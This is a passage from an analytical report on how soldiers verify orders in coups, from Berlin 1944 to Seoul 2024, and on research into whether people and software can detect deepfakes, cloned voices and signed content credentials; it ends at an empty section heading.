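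Remer wrote an account two days later, which a German journal printed as Remer and Schlee's *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli* (1954). He recalled that he never received a written order and that the whole business felt wrong. When an officer rang to demand guards on behalf of another general, Remer answered that only a general who was his superior could give him orders. He obeyed Hase, who was his superior, and by half past six his companies had closed off the district.

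The check came from Lieutenant Hans Hagen, a propaganda ministry official attached to the battalion, who acted without orders. He thought he had seen the retired Field Marshal Walther von Brauchitsch driving through Berlin in full uniform. According to Hagen's *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli* (1955), the announcement that "the Wehrmacht" had taken power also bothered him because it named no person. He went by motorcycle to Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, who knew about the bomb but not about the coup. Hagen later called the man in the car the "supposed" field marshal, so a mistaken sighting may have helped expose the plot.

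Hase forbade Remer to visit Goebbels, but Remer went anyway. Goebbels put him through to Hitler, who asked whether Remer recognised his voice. Remer said he did. Hitler then placed Remer under his own direct command until Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, arrived. Goebbels had no authority over a battalion, but Hitler was supreme commander and could release Remer from Hase's orders.

Remer had good reason to stress his early doubts, because the regime was hunting for officers who had helped the plot. In October Hitler's secretary, Martin Bormann, wrote that a trial had produced a different version, in which Remer was at first inclined to carry out all his orders and went to Goebbels only after Hase allowed it. The security police replied that the trials had confirmed the main points of Remer's account, but that nobody had ever questioned him. In both versions, he sealed off the district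 before checking his orders.

The call also did less to end the coup than the usual story suggests. Remer spoke to Hitler at about seven, and the plotters' headquarters was a ten-minute walk away, but Heinemann shows that the first men of the Guard Battalion reached its courtyard shortly before midnight. By then a group of staff officers inside the building had ended the coup. They had heard the radio contradict their chief all evening. At nine o'clock they asked Olbricht what was going on, and when he had no convincing answer they fetched weapons, freed Fromm and arrested the plotters. Lancaster University's *CWD Honorary Researcher Publishes Article on Hitler Assassination Plot* explains that the legend lasted because Nazi propagandists preferred a fanatical hero, Remer boasted about his part after the war, and the staff officers did not want theirs mentioned.

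Fromm then ordered a firing squad from the battalion to shoot Stauffenberg, Olbricht and two others for acting without authority. Fromm no longer had the authority to give that order, because Hitler had already replaced him with Himmler and told the army not to obey him.

### What a cloned voice would have changed

Remer's check would be much weaker today because voices can be cloned. Goebbels, who had an interest in the result, placed the call, and Hitler chose the test. Suppose Remer thought it equally likely that Hitler was alive or dead. Suppose also that Goebbels had a 90% chance of getting Hitler on the line if he was alive, and perhaps a 2% chance of finding a good enough mimic if he was dead. Hearing the voice would then raise the chance that Hitler was alive to 98%. If cloning gave Goebbels a 60% chance of faking a dead Hitler's voice convincingly, the same call would raise it only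 to 60%.

If the bomb had killed Hitler, the regime would have gained the most from cloning his voice. Ministers could have issued orders in it for hours or days. The radio would not have exposed them, because Goebbels controlled that too. Fromm had a better way to check whether Hitler was alive. He rang Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, whom he knew, at the headquarters where the bomb had gone off.

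The plotters could have used a clone of Fromm's voice. They held him prisoner and were already signing his name, and regional commanders who telephoned Berlin needed to hear him confirm the orders. Olbricht and Stauffenberg also told their staff that the radio reports were a propaganda lie. Voice cloning would have made that claim easier to believe.

Remer could not pass his proof on to others either. When someone told a colonel with the armoured troops about Hitler's personal order, the colonel answered that only General Heinz Guderian commanded the tanks. Remer had to rely on another officer to find out which side the armoured troops were on.

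### Spain, 23 February 1981

At 6:23 p.m. Lieutenant-Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 civil guards into the Spanish parliament, fired into the ceiling and took the deputies and the cabinet hostage. In Valencia General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets and declared a state of emergency, pending instructions from King Juan Carlos. The plotters told other officers that the king approved. The claim was believable because General Alfonso Armada, who hoped to lead the new government, had spent years on the king's staff.

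General José Juste commanded the armoured division outside Madrid, whose tanks could have decided the outcome of the coup. Officers at his headquarters told him that Armada was at the palace with the king. Juste rang the palace and asked for Armada. Sabino Fernández Campo, the secretary of the royal household, answered that Armada was not there and was not expected. Juste then stopped his units from moving into the capital.

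His check was better than Remer's because he placed the call himself and asked about a detail of the plotters' story that the palace could confirm or deny.

The king then telephoned the regional commanders one after another. They could hear a familiar voice and ask questions, but none of them knew for certain what the king had told the others or could prove to his own staff what the king had said. Later that evening the king sent them a telex confirming that he had ordered the civil authorities and the joint chiefs of staff to uphold the constitutional order, and that any military measure would need the joint chiefs' approval. A commander could show this text to his subordinates, but a telex by itself proved little about its sender, as German commanders had learned in 1944.

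At about a quarter past one in the morning, the king appeared on television in uniform and read out the telex he had sent the generals. Soldiers had occupied the state broadcaster the previous evening, but they left in time for a crew to reach the palace. After the broadcast, captains and sergeants knew what the generals knew, and knew that everyone else did too. Milans del Bosch withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around midday.

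Using several channels helped because the plotters would have had to corrupt all of them. Suppose they had a 20% chance of faking or distorting the message on each of three channels. If those chances were independent, the chance of corrupting all three would be 0.8%. But every message started with the king, so extra channels did little to protect against coercion. If there was also a 5% chance that someone was coercing him, the total risk would be about 5.8%, nearly all of it from coercion.

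Spain's constitution makes the king supreme commander, but a minister normally has to countersign his official acts, and Tejero was holding the ministers, so the king's authority to act alone was unclear. Telling the generals to follow the joint chiefs was sensible because it sent them back to an existing chain of command, but many of them probably obeyed out of personal loyalty to the king. If he had backed the coup, the same calls, telex and broadcast would have been just as authentic, and the generals might have followed him into an illegal government.

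### Turkey, 15 July 2016

The Turkish plotters sent their martial law orders through the armed forces' message system from inside the General Staff headquarters in Ankara. The orders, issued in the name of a "Peace at Home Council", appointed officers to take over the provinces. An officer who received one could tell that it had come through the correct system, but not whether the chief of the general staff had approved it.

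During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the plotters took the chief of the general staff, General Hulusi Akar, prisoner, but he refused to endorse the coup. They also seized the air force commander at a wedding. An officer who wanted to confirm the plotters' orders with the country's top commanders would have found several of them out of reach.

Shortly after midnight Tijen Karaş, a newsreader on the state channel TRT, read the plotters' statement on air. She later said that soldiers had forced her to at gunpoint. The newsreader and studio were real, but the statement carried no general's name. Within about 15 minutes President Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk by video call, with the presenter holding her phone to the studio camera, and asked people to go into the streets. Then General Ümit Dündar, commander of the First Army in Istanbul, told television viewers by telephone that the coup was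 the work of a small group and that the chain of command did not support it.

Dündar's statement was more credible than the same statement from Erdoğan, because a president under attack would be expected to claim that the army was loyal. Dündar led one of the country's largest formations and was risking his life by opposing the rebels. He also contradicted the messages' claim that the armed forces as a whole had taken over. Erdoğan appointed him acting chief of staff, which gave officers a lawful superior to call while Akar was a prisoner.

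The plot's weak point was that no top commander would speak for it. In 2016 the plotters could make a newsreader read their statement, but they could not make Akar endorse it. Today they might broadcast a deepfake of Akar endorsing the orders, and Dündar would then look like one general disagreeing with his chief. Erdoğan's call, which showed a small face on a phone, would also be easy to fake. His landing in Istanbul a few hours later and his appearance in front of a crowd would be harder to fake.

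About 250 people died resisting the coup. Some of the soldiers involved said their officers had told them they were going on an exercise or responding to a terrorist threat. Trial courts nevertheless gave life sentences to many junior participants, including air force cadets.

### Seoul, 3 December 2024

In the first three cases, an officer who reached the right person could learn that the orders did not have the backing they were said to have. In South Korea, the orders did come from the president, through the real chain of command. Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law live on television at about 10:30 p.m. The army's chief of staff, whom he had appointed martial law commander, then banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly.

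South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. Police and soldiers tried to seal off the Assembly building, and special forces landed by helicopter and broke in through windows. Staff piled up furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at them. At about one in the morning, all 190 lawmakers inside, out of 300, voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift the decree about three and a half hours later, after it had lasted around six hours, according to The New Indian Express' *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* (2026).

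The troops could probably have stopped the vote. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Special Warfare Command, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and bring out the people inside, and that he did not pass the order on. Yoon denied telling him to remove lawmakers. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his superior also told him to bring lawmakers out, and that he held reinforcements back from the bridge leading to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police carried out their duties.

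Nobody in this account doubted that the orders were authentic. Most soldiers obeyed the first order, to go to the Assembly, but many balked at the next one. Older Koreans remembered that troops had killed protesters in Gwangju under martial law in 1980.

The courts took far longer to decide what the soldiers had faced in a few hours.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Constitutional Court | Removed Yoon because the decree lacked legal grounds and broke the required procedure |
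| February 2026 | Seoul district court | Life sentence for leading an insurrection, which Yoon has appealed |
| July 2026 | Supreme Court | Upheld seven years for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the proclamation and using guards to resist arrest |
| November 2026 | Supreme Court | Ordered a retrial of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo |
| December 2026 | Seoul High Court | Cut Yoon's sentence for drone flights over North Korea from 30 years to 23 |

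The July ruling shows how a leader can hide the defect in a genuine order. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office, and several later testified that he simply told them his decision. He left out nine others or notified them too late. The government then falsified the official proclamation to make it look as if he had followed the rules, and destroyed the document, which was the only forged paper in the affair.

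In overturning Han's conviction, South Korea's top court distinguished between his conduct before and after the declaration. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026), the judges did not find Han guilty over his part in summoning ministers beforehand. They held that he took part in the insurrection afterwards, when he pressed ministers to sign the decree and discussed blockading the Assembly. They also upheld his convictions for signing a backdated proclamation and having it destroyed. ABC News' *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-PM* (2026) reports that the conviction was overturned because prosecutors had not sufficiently proven their case, which makes the ruling sound like an acquittal.

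The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the court found Yoon approved the drone flights to provoke North Korea and so create conditions for martial law. The judges found he believed he could use his powers as commander-in-chief "for political gains". The orders looked like ordinary military business, and the crews launching the drones could not have seen this purpose in them.

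### The duty to refuse

Under military law, soldiers should generally presume that a superior's order is lawful, but they must refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. Under the American Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and it is "disobeyed at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. German soldiers must not obey an order if doing so would be a crime. Under the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, a soldier accused of a war crime can plead superior orders only if he had a legal duty to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful.

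An Israeli court gave the best-known account of what "manifestly" means. In October 1956, border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim who were coming home after the start of a curfew they had not heard about. Judge Benjamin Halevy ruled that a manifestly unlawful order is one over which a black flag seems to fly, so a soldier can recognise it without a lawyer.

Orders in a coup seldom look plainly unlawful. Officers tell a battalion to close a street, guard a television station or escort a minister, and the same order would be proper in a real emergency. Its lawfulness depends on events in offices that the soldiers can't see. Remer's cordon would have been right if party leaders had really tried to seize power. Because orders are presumed lawful, soldiers are expected to obey. The exception for plainly unlawful orders rarely applies until the soldiers are already in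 position and somebody orders them to fire on a crowd or drag out a member of parliament.

A lieutenant outside the National Assembly in Seoul would have had to judge whether the country faced anything like a war and whether the cabinet had properly discussed the decree. The courts took 19 months to settle the second question. The ban on the Assembly's activities was unlawful as written, because the constitution lets martial law restrict the government and the courts but not the legislature. Anybody who knew the constitution well could have seen this that night, but few soldiers arriving by helicopter would have remembered the clause.

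Obeying and refusing can also have nearly equal expected harms. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 90% chance that an order is lawful. Refusing a lawful order does 10 units of harm, and obeying an unlawful one does 100. Obeying then has an expected harm of 10 and refusing an expected harm of 9, which are too close to guide the choice much. But if the officer can move slowly for two hours, which does 2 units of harm, and expects the facts to be clear by then, delay is easily the best choice. Many soldiers in Seoul seem to have done something like this, and the vote came about two and a half hours after the declaration.

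Delay is sometimes more harmful. In Ankara and Madrid, the lawful government also needed units to act quickly on its behalf, and a loyal battalion that waits for certainty can lose the bridge it should be holding. Delay also helps whichever side already holds the important buildings.

The Berlin case is harder because an order can come from the lawful commander of a criminal state. Under the rules in force in 1944, Remer obeyed the right man. In 1952 a West German court convicted him of defaming the plotters, whom he had called traitors, and held that the Nazi state had not been a state under the rule of law. In 1968 West Germany added to its constitution a right for all Germans to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. A soldier would still have to judge correctly when this right applies, probably with little time and poor information.

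### Whom would better authentication help?

Better authentication helps whoever is entitled to use it, and in some crises that person is breaking the law. The four cases would have gone differently if every order had required the personal digital signature of the commander it named.

| Case | Could those behind the unlawful orders have signed them? | Whom would signatures have helped? |
|---|---|---|
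| Berlin, 1944 | Not in Fromm's name, unless they forced him | Hitler's regime |
| Spain, 1981 | Milans del Bosch could sign for his own region, but nobody could sign for the king | The elected government |
| Turkey, 2016 | Not in Akar's name, unless they forced him | The elected government |
| South Korea, 2024 | Yes, all of them | Yoon on the night, and his prosecutors afterwards |

Elite officers, many of whom could have signed orders themselves, led 191 of the coup attempts that Albrecht and colleagues counted. Adding the estimated 148 self-coup attempts gives 339 in which the lawbreakers may have held valid keys. By this rough count, strict authentication would hinder lawbreakers only in the 286 attempts that combat officers led, slightly under half of all cases. The two data sets cover different years, and a president who remains free can revoke a disloyal general's key, so the true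 share may well be higher. Usually nobody below a president can revoke the president's own key.

In a self-coup, a colonel who does not want to storm a parliament can stall by asking headquarters to confirm the order. A valid signature arriving within seconds would remove that excuse. The delays that protected the National Assembly might have been shorter if each order had been verified this way.

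On the other hand, signatures and written orders leave a record. Yoon and General Kwak disagree about what Yoon told him by telephone, and a signed order would have settled the dispute. The falsified proclamation would have been harder to produce if an office outside the president's control had recorded when officials signed each document, since a paper completed after the event would show the later time. These benefits depend on soldiers refusing to act on unrecorded telephone orders, which an army can teach in peacetime but may find hard to enforce when the caller is the president.

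A government could also give parliament an authenticated channel to the armed forces. When lawmakers in Seoul voted to end martial law, troops could learn of the vote from their phones, but their formal orders still came from the president, who took more than three hours to comply. A message signed by the Assembly's speaker and sent directly to every unit would have given officers lawful grounds to withdraw at once. Such a channel would work less well after a disputed election in which two rival parliaments each elect a speaker. Whoever issued the signing keys would have to decide which speaker was legitimate, and soldiers would again have to guess whom the others meant to obey.

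## Whether people can tell, and whether fakes change what they do

On the night of martial law in Seoul, soldiers outside the National Assembly could follow the vote on their phones. Much of what soldiers learn in a crisis reaches them this way, without a code or signature to authenticate it, so they have to judge whether it is real by looking and listening. Psychologists and engineers have measured how well people do this and whether software does better. They know much less about what people do once they believe a fake, and most of their test subjects were students or volunteers recruited online.

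### Faces and video

On average, people are only slightly better than chance at telling real clips from fakes. Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies with 86,155 participants in 2024 and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, according to Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026). People did best with voices, at 62%, but that figure rests on only eight results and has a wide margin of error, as *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies with 13,197 people and found an accuracy of 56.1% for still pictures of faces.

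People who can't tell whether an image or video is fake tend to assume it is real. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 2,203 students 200 faces each, and the students took 69% of the AI-made faces for real. Another 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second videos and were right about 63% of them, but took half of the fakes for real. Those fakes came from a 2020 collection of face swaps and similar edits, so the students had an easier task than viewers of current material.

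In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 untrained viewers 36 clips, half of them made with newer generators, Google's Veo 3 and two other systems. The viewers were right 60% of the time. The most relevant test for false news of a coup comes from Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They took 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and had nine video generators continue each one from its first frame. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as fake, but only 52.9% of those from closed generators, and 40.7% of those from one closed generator, Seedance 2.0.

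Choosing observant people to spot fakes would help a little. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, were only modestly better at spotting AI-made ones, and some ordinary participants beat them. An army would also need to test people separately on faces and voices, since *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that skill at one does not simply carry over to the other.

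### Cloned voices

A voice clone has to sound both human and like a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested the two separately, using clones of 220 speakers made with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. They played pairs of recordings to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one recording was a clone of the speaker in the other, the typical listener said yes 83% of the time, compared with 11% when the recordings were of two different people with similar voices. Another 300 people heard single recordings and judged whether each was human or AI-made. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

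Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less difference. In their first comparison, 50 listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real recordings to be human. In a second, with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths, stutters and noise from every recording, real or cloned, which took away some clues a listener might use. A forger can clean up a recording too, but has less control over a live call.

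Müller and Choong ran the largest of these tests as an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments about voices from 138 systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. Accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1% between the two games, and Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. They may be right, but part of the fall could have other causes, because at least some of the genuine clips were different and players chose to take part. The steady result for fakes is less reassuring because many of the 138 systems are old. Players recognised only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial voice generators, which a forger would be likely to use.

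| Test | Fakes that people recognised | Genuine items that people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Still faces, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 31% | 67% |
| Ten-second videos, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 50% | 75% |
| Voices, Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 67% |
| Voices, first comparison by Lavan and colleagues | 42% | 62% |
| Voices, second comparison by Lavan and colleagues | 30% | 72% |
| Voices, Müller and Choong | 71% | 64% |

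At these rates, a commander learns little about whether a voice is real by listening to it. Suppose a voicemail in the chief of staff's voice is equally likely to be genuine or cloned. If the commander decides that it sounds human, the chance that it is genuine rises from 50% to 63% at the rates Barrington and colleagues measured, and to 52% at the rates in the first comparison by Lavan and colleagues.

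Professional training helps, though less than a court might assume. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the three forensic examiners in the Czech Republic who routinely compared voices for criminal cases. Listening without their tools, the two caught 94% of English sentences from a 2022 cloning system, but only 65% from a version of ElevenLabs used in 2024. In Czech, their working language, the figures were 84% and 63%. The two made opposite errors on the Czech ElevenLabs test. One classified every genuine sentence correctly but missed 12 of the 16 cloned ones. The other caught all 16 clones but also called 11 of 16 genuine sentences fake.

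One examiner then analysed the Czech recordings with the usual casework software, which estimates how strongly two recordings point to the same speaker. Two of the four complete ElevenLabs clones scored within the range of the genuine recordings, and the examiner did not flag either as possibly synthetic. The software measures how closely a voice resembles the reference, which a clone is designed to imitate, and it was not built to detect clones.

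### A voice the listener knows

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested 1,290 listeners on real and cloned voices of 100 American public figures. Most of the listeners didn't know the voices well, and in 78% of trials they couldn't pick the speaker's name from four choices, whereas a colonel may have talked to the chief of staff every week for years. The listeners judged a clone and a real recording of the same person to be different people in 41% of responses, but they made the same judgment 31% of the time about two real recordings of one person from different interviews. Listeners who don't know a voice well reject many genuine recordings as well as many clones, so an officer who hears something odd in a general's voice may be hearing only tiredness or a bad line.

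People who know a voice well may be better at spotting fakes of it. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* had 47 people rate recordings and clones of a friend's voice, and 47 strangers rate the same voices. Strangers tended to rate the clones more highly than the recordings, for example as more trustworthy, while friends rated them lower or about the same. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people who heard a clone of a familiar voice often remarked on both the likeness and the differences. Neither result shows that friends would have caught an impostor, since the first experiment measured judgments of qualities such as competence and the second concerned an animated character. San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) tested detection itself in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, asking 54 Spanish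 and Japanese speakers to sort real voices from artificial ones, some familiar and some not. Average accuracy was 59%.

### What detection software can do

Software can detect fakes much better than people can when the material resembles its training data. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game correctly classified 94.5% of the clips. They had trained it partly on public data, and the clips came largely from public collections, so the two may have overlapped. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on voices from systems that build speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence.

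Detection programs can do far worse on unfamiliar material. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested two programs on the still faces. One was right 97% of the time and the other 79%, while the students did about as well as guessing. They then tested two different programs on the videos, which came from a collection that neither had trained on. These programs were right 49% and 39% of the time, and the students beat both. The better program called 86% of the genuine videos fake.

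Liang and colleagues tested seven established video detectors on their crisis clips, using a scale on which 100% means a tool always rates a fake as more suspicious than a genuine clip and 50% means it does no better than chance. The seven had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on public test sets, but their averages on the crisis clips ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%. The researchers also tested AI models trained specifically to detect fake videos. When they simulated what happens to a clip as people share it online, the proportion of fakes these models caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

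Detectors fail in these conditions because most of them look for small traces that a generator leaves in a file, such as unnatural skin texture or an odd pattern in the high frequencies of a voice. A new generator leaves different traces, and the detector may not have been trained on its output. Messaging apps and social networks also compress files by discarding detail that people barely notice, which often includes the traces. Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it on another phone adds echo and room noise, which can hide much of what was left. Gazis and colleagues add that forgers often smooth and re-encode their work as a normal last step, so they may remove some traces without trying to defeat a detector.

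Detection tools can disagree about the same clip, as a Philippine case shows. On 4 February 2026, after a committee of the House of Representatives dismissed two impeachment complaints against President Marcos, a Facebook user posted a video in which he appeared to boast of having "a lot of dogs in Congress". It drew more than 76,000 views. VERA Files' *Video of Marcos saying he has ‘a lot of dogs in Congress’* (2026) says the fact-checkers sent it to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a specialist team in India. Three audio tools did not classify the voice as AI-generated, and some labelled it authentic. A video tool put the chance of a deepfake at 98.5%, and an expert noticed that the face moved separately from the rest of the head.

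The three audio tools may have been right that the voice was not a clone. VERA Files thought it sounded more like the president's late father than like the president, so a human mimic could have recorded it. If each tool caught 95% of clones and their errors were independent, all three would miss a clone only once in 8,000 attempts. So either the voice was not a clone, or the tools catch far fewer than 95% of clones in clips like this one, or they tend to miss the same clones. Someone who had only the audio results might have concluded that Marcos really said it. The best evidence came from ordinary reporting. The fact-checkers found the news graphic that the forger had animated, and traced its photograph of Marcos to a speech he gave in India in August 2025.

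### Why a 95% accurate detector still misleads

Even a detector that kept its accuracy outside the laboratory would raise many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose an army's press office checks 1,000 clips of its generals, 10 of them fake, with a tool that correctly classifies 95% of fakes and 95% of genuine clips. The tool will flag 9 or 10 of the fakes and about 50 of the 990 genuine clips. About 16% of the flagged clips are fake, so an officer who treats every flag as proof will dismiss about five genuine statements for each fake caught.

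A flag is much more likely to be correct when fakes are common. If half of the 1,000 clips were fake, 95% of the same tool's flags would be correct. Users therefore need some idea of how many fakes are in circulation, which they lack on the first night of a coup. A second tool would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In that case, about 78% of the clips that both flagged would be fake, even if only 10 in 1,000 clips overall were. But engineers often train detectors on the same collections, so the tools can make the same mistakes.

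False alarms also help anyone who wants to discredit a genuine speech. If someone runs a real speech through 20 detection tools, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will flag it as fake. They can then share a screenshot of that result alone, much as screenshots from a single online detector circulated after the confession in Myanmar.

### From believing to acting

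Researchers have compared deepfakes with other material, usually by asking people how credible they found a clip, how they felt and whether they would share it. *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) pooled 24 such experiments with 20,685 participants from ten countries. It found that deepfakes heightened people's emotions, but that their effects on credibility and the intention to share depended on how much people knew about judging media.

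Fake video seems more persuasive than other fakes, but it also gives viewers more to check. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) cites research in which people were more easily fooled by video deepfakes than by fake audio or cheapfakes, and more likely to share them. It also cites an experiment in which people told real political speeches from fabricated ones more accurately when they saw and heard the speaker than when they read the words. Forgers have less to get wrong in a written announcement, which has no lips to match or voice to copy, so text may be a better choice for them than its crude appearance suggests.

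Sharing matters because a fabricated allegiance statement works best when officers know that other officers have seen it. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) links overconfidence about spotting AI-made video to a greater intention to share. The study used 42 clips about everyday health, environmental and entertainment topics, half of them made with AI. The link is a correlation, and people risk nothing by stating an intention, but it suggests that those who pass on a fake may include people who are sure they would have noticed it. An officer forwarding a video of a rebel general to colleagues would take a much greater risk and might think harder first.

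General warnings about fakes do little to improve accuracy. In an experiment with political deepfakes described in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), people did only slightly better than chance even after a warning or with money at stake. Advice on what to look for produced small improvements at best. Practice with immediate feedback helps somewhat more. Müller and Choong's players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than fifteen, with no further gain after about twenty. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% accuracy in experiments meant to improve people's detection of fake faces. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* also reports that showing people a detector's verdict can improve their judgments, but that a wrong verdict can mislead them.

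A warning about one specific falsehood, like Ukraine's in March 2022, works differently because it tells people which claim to distrust, so they don't need to spot flaws in the picture. A correction that supplies a fact works the same way. In one of the liar's dividend experiments, a fact-check removed the small advantage a politician had gained by claiming a scandal was fake. But those participants were reading about old scandals and had time to receive the correction. A unit that has already left its barracks may get it too late.

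None of these experiments gave a soldier or police officer a forged order and measured whether they obeyed it. An army may have run such a test without publishing it. The civilian studies show that people often fail to spot a fake clip despite its flaws, and that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. They can't show how often an officer would obey, because an officer is in some ways better placed to judge a clip than a volunteer wearing headphones at home, and in other ways much worse placed.

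An officer knows the general's habits, the day's events and what the unit was supposed to do next, the kind of knowledge that stopped Malet. Volunteers in most tests heard short clips without context and could not call anyone to check. But they had nothing to fear from a wrong answer, and the researchers had usually told them that some clips were fake. An officer who receives an order at four in the morning may not be thinking about forgery, and refusing a genuine order could end a career. Loyalty may matter more than these factors, as it seemed to for many of the Sudanese commenters who defended an order in a general's cloned voice.

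An exercise would be a better test. Companies send their staff fake phishing emails and count how many click. A headquarters could send units a harmless forged order, in a cloned voice to some and in writing to others, and count how many called back to check it. Commanders might not want to publish the results, especially bad ones.

### The fakes nobody caught

Real incidents can't settle the question either, because only fakes that somebody exposed are on record. Exposing the "dogs in Congress" video took a fact-checking organisation, a specialist team abroad, a news site whose original graphic was still online and a president whose real statements reporters follow closely. Few of these exist where a junta controls the press. If forgers made 100 fakes in each of two countries, and journalists exposed 60 in one and 10 in the other, the first country would seem to have six times as many fakes.

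Good fakes are also less likely to be exposed. If forgers made 100 crude fakes and 20 good ones, and people caught 80% of the crude ones but only 20% of the good ones, the record would hold 80 crude fakes and 4 good ones. Good fakes would make up about 5% of known cases but 17% of the real total. The misspelt rank badges and frozen faces in the recorded cases may therefore reflect how people catch fakes as much as how forgers make them. Software may not correct this bias. Liang and colleagues collected 633 generated clips that all five of their reviewers had labelled real. On those clips, the seven established detectors averaged 47.5%, slightly worse than chance.

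The record can also overcount fakes. Governments have an interest in calling an embarrassing recording fake, and if nobody can check, a real complaint from the ranks may be counted as a forgery. India's unidentified men in uniform are a possible example.

It is harder to say whether known fakes succeed less often than unknown ones. A forged order that sent tanks to a parliament would probably come to light because it would attract investigators, but an order to stay put would leave much less trace. Barrington and colleagues recount that in January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. Anyone who obeyed stayed at home, as did many people who had never meant to vote. Similarly, a battalion that stayed in its barracks for two hours because of a false message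 would look much like one whose commander was waiting to see who won.

Fabricated statements of allegiance may be hardest to find when they succeed. If a false declaration in a general's name brought enough officers over to the rebels, the new government would have no reason to investigate it, and the general might decide it was safer to say the declaration was genuine.

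## Protecting what officials say in public

A battalion can refuse to move until it receives a code or a signature, but its soldiers see a general's televised statement the same way everyone else does, often as a clip forwarded by a friend. Governments and technology companies have tried several ways to help people recognise genuine statements and discount false ones. Nearly all of them work best when the official is free to speak, but during a contested transfer of power he may be under arrest or in hospital.

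### A signed record attached to the file

Content credentials apply digital signatures to photographs, video and sound. When a defence ministry films a general, the camera, or the software that saves the file, records who made the recording, when, and with what equipment. It then signs that record together with a digest of the footage, much as an officer's card signs an order. If an editor trims the clip and adds subtitles, the editing program attaches a second signed record that lists the changes and refers to the first. A viewer's software recomputes the digest and checks the signatures against a list of trusted certificates. If someone has altered what the general says, the digests no longer match.

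*Content Credentials* (2025), by the NSA and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts, recommends signed credentials "especially for high-level officials' media". The agencies reason that once an official signs everything, a forger will struggle to explain why a new video has no signature. They treat defence as a field that could benefit, but the early users they name are mostly technology and media companies, such as Google, Microsoft and the BBC.

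The record is easy to lose. Many apps discard it when they compress a file, and filming a television with a phone creates a new file without it. The agencies therefore suggest adding an invisible watermark to the picture and keeping a fingerprint of each file in a database, so that software can match a copy that has lost its record to the original. Unless the website or app displays the record, viewers have to install a browser extension or upload the clip to a checking site, which few soldiers would do during a coup.

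A missing credential is weak evidence that a clip is fake unless nearly all genuine copies keep theirs. Suppose that genuine and fake clips of a general are equally common on soldiers' phones, that the ministry signs everything it publishes, and that nine in ten genuine copies lose their credentials on the way. A soldier who sees an unsigned clip should still put the chance that it is genuine at 47%. If only one genuine copy in twenty lost its credentials, the chance would fall to about 5%.

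The agencies warn that a lack of provenance information should not automatically count against a file, but they expect the public may come to suspect unsigned media if most media carry credentials. That would hurt people without a ministry's support. A colonel who refuses an illegal order may have only an old phone, while the president giving the order has a press office and a camera that signs its footage.

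Valid records can also mislead. A forger can point a camera that signs its images at a screen showing a deepfake. In September 2025 the camera maker Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its models could sign an image it had not taken. Some credentials use the 256-bit elliptic curves that Valsorda suspects somebody has broken. Plotters who capture a ministry's press office may also capture its signing keys, so their first announcement could carry a valid signature.

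### Warning people in advance

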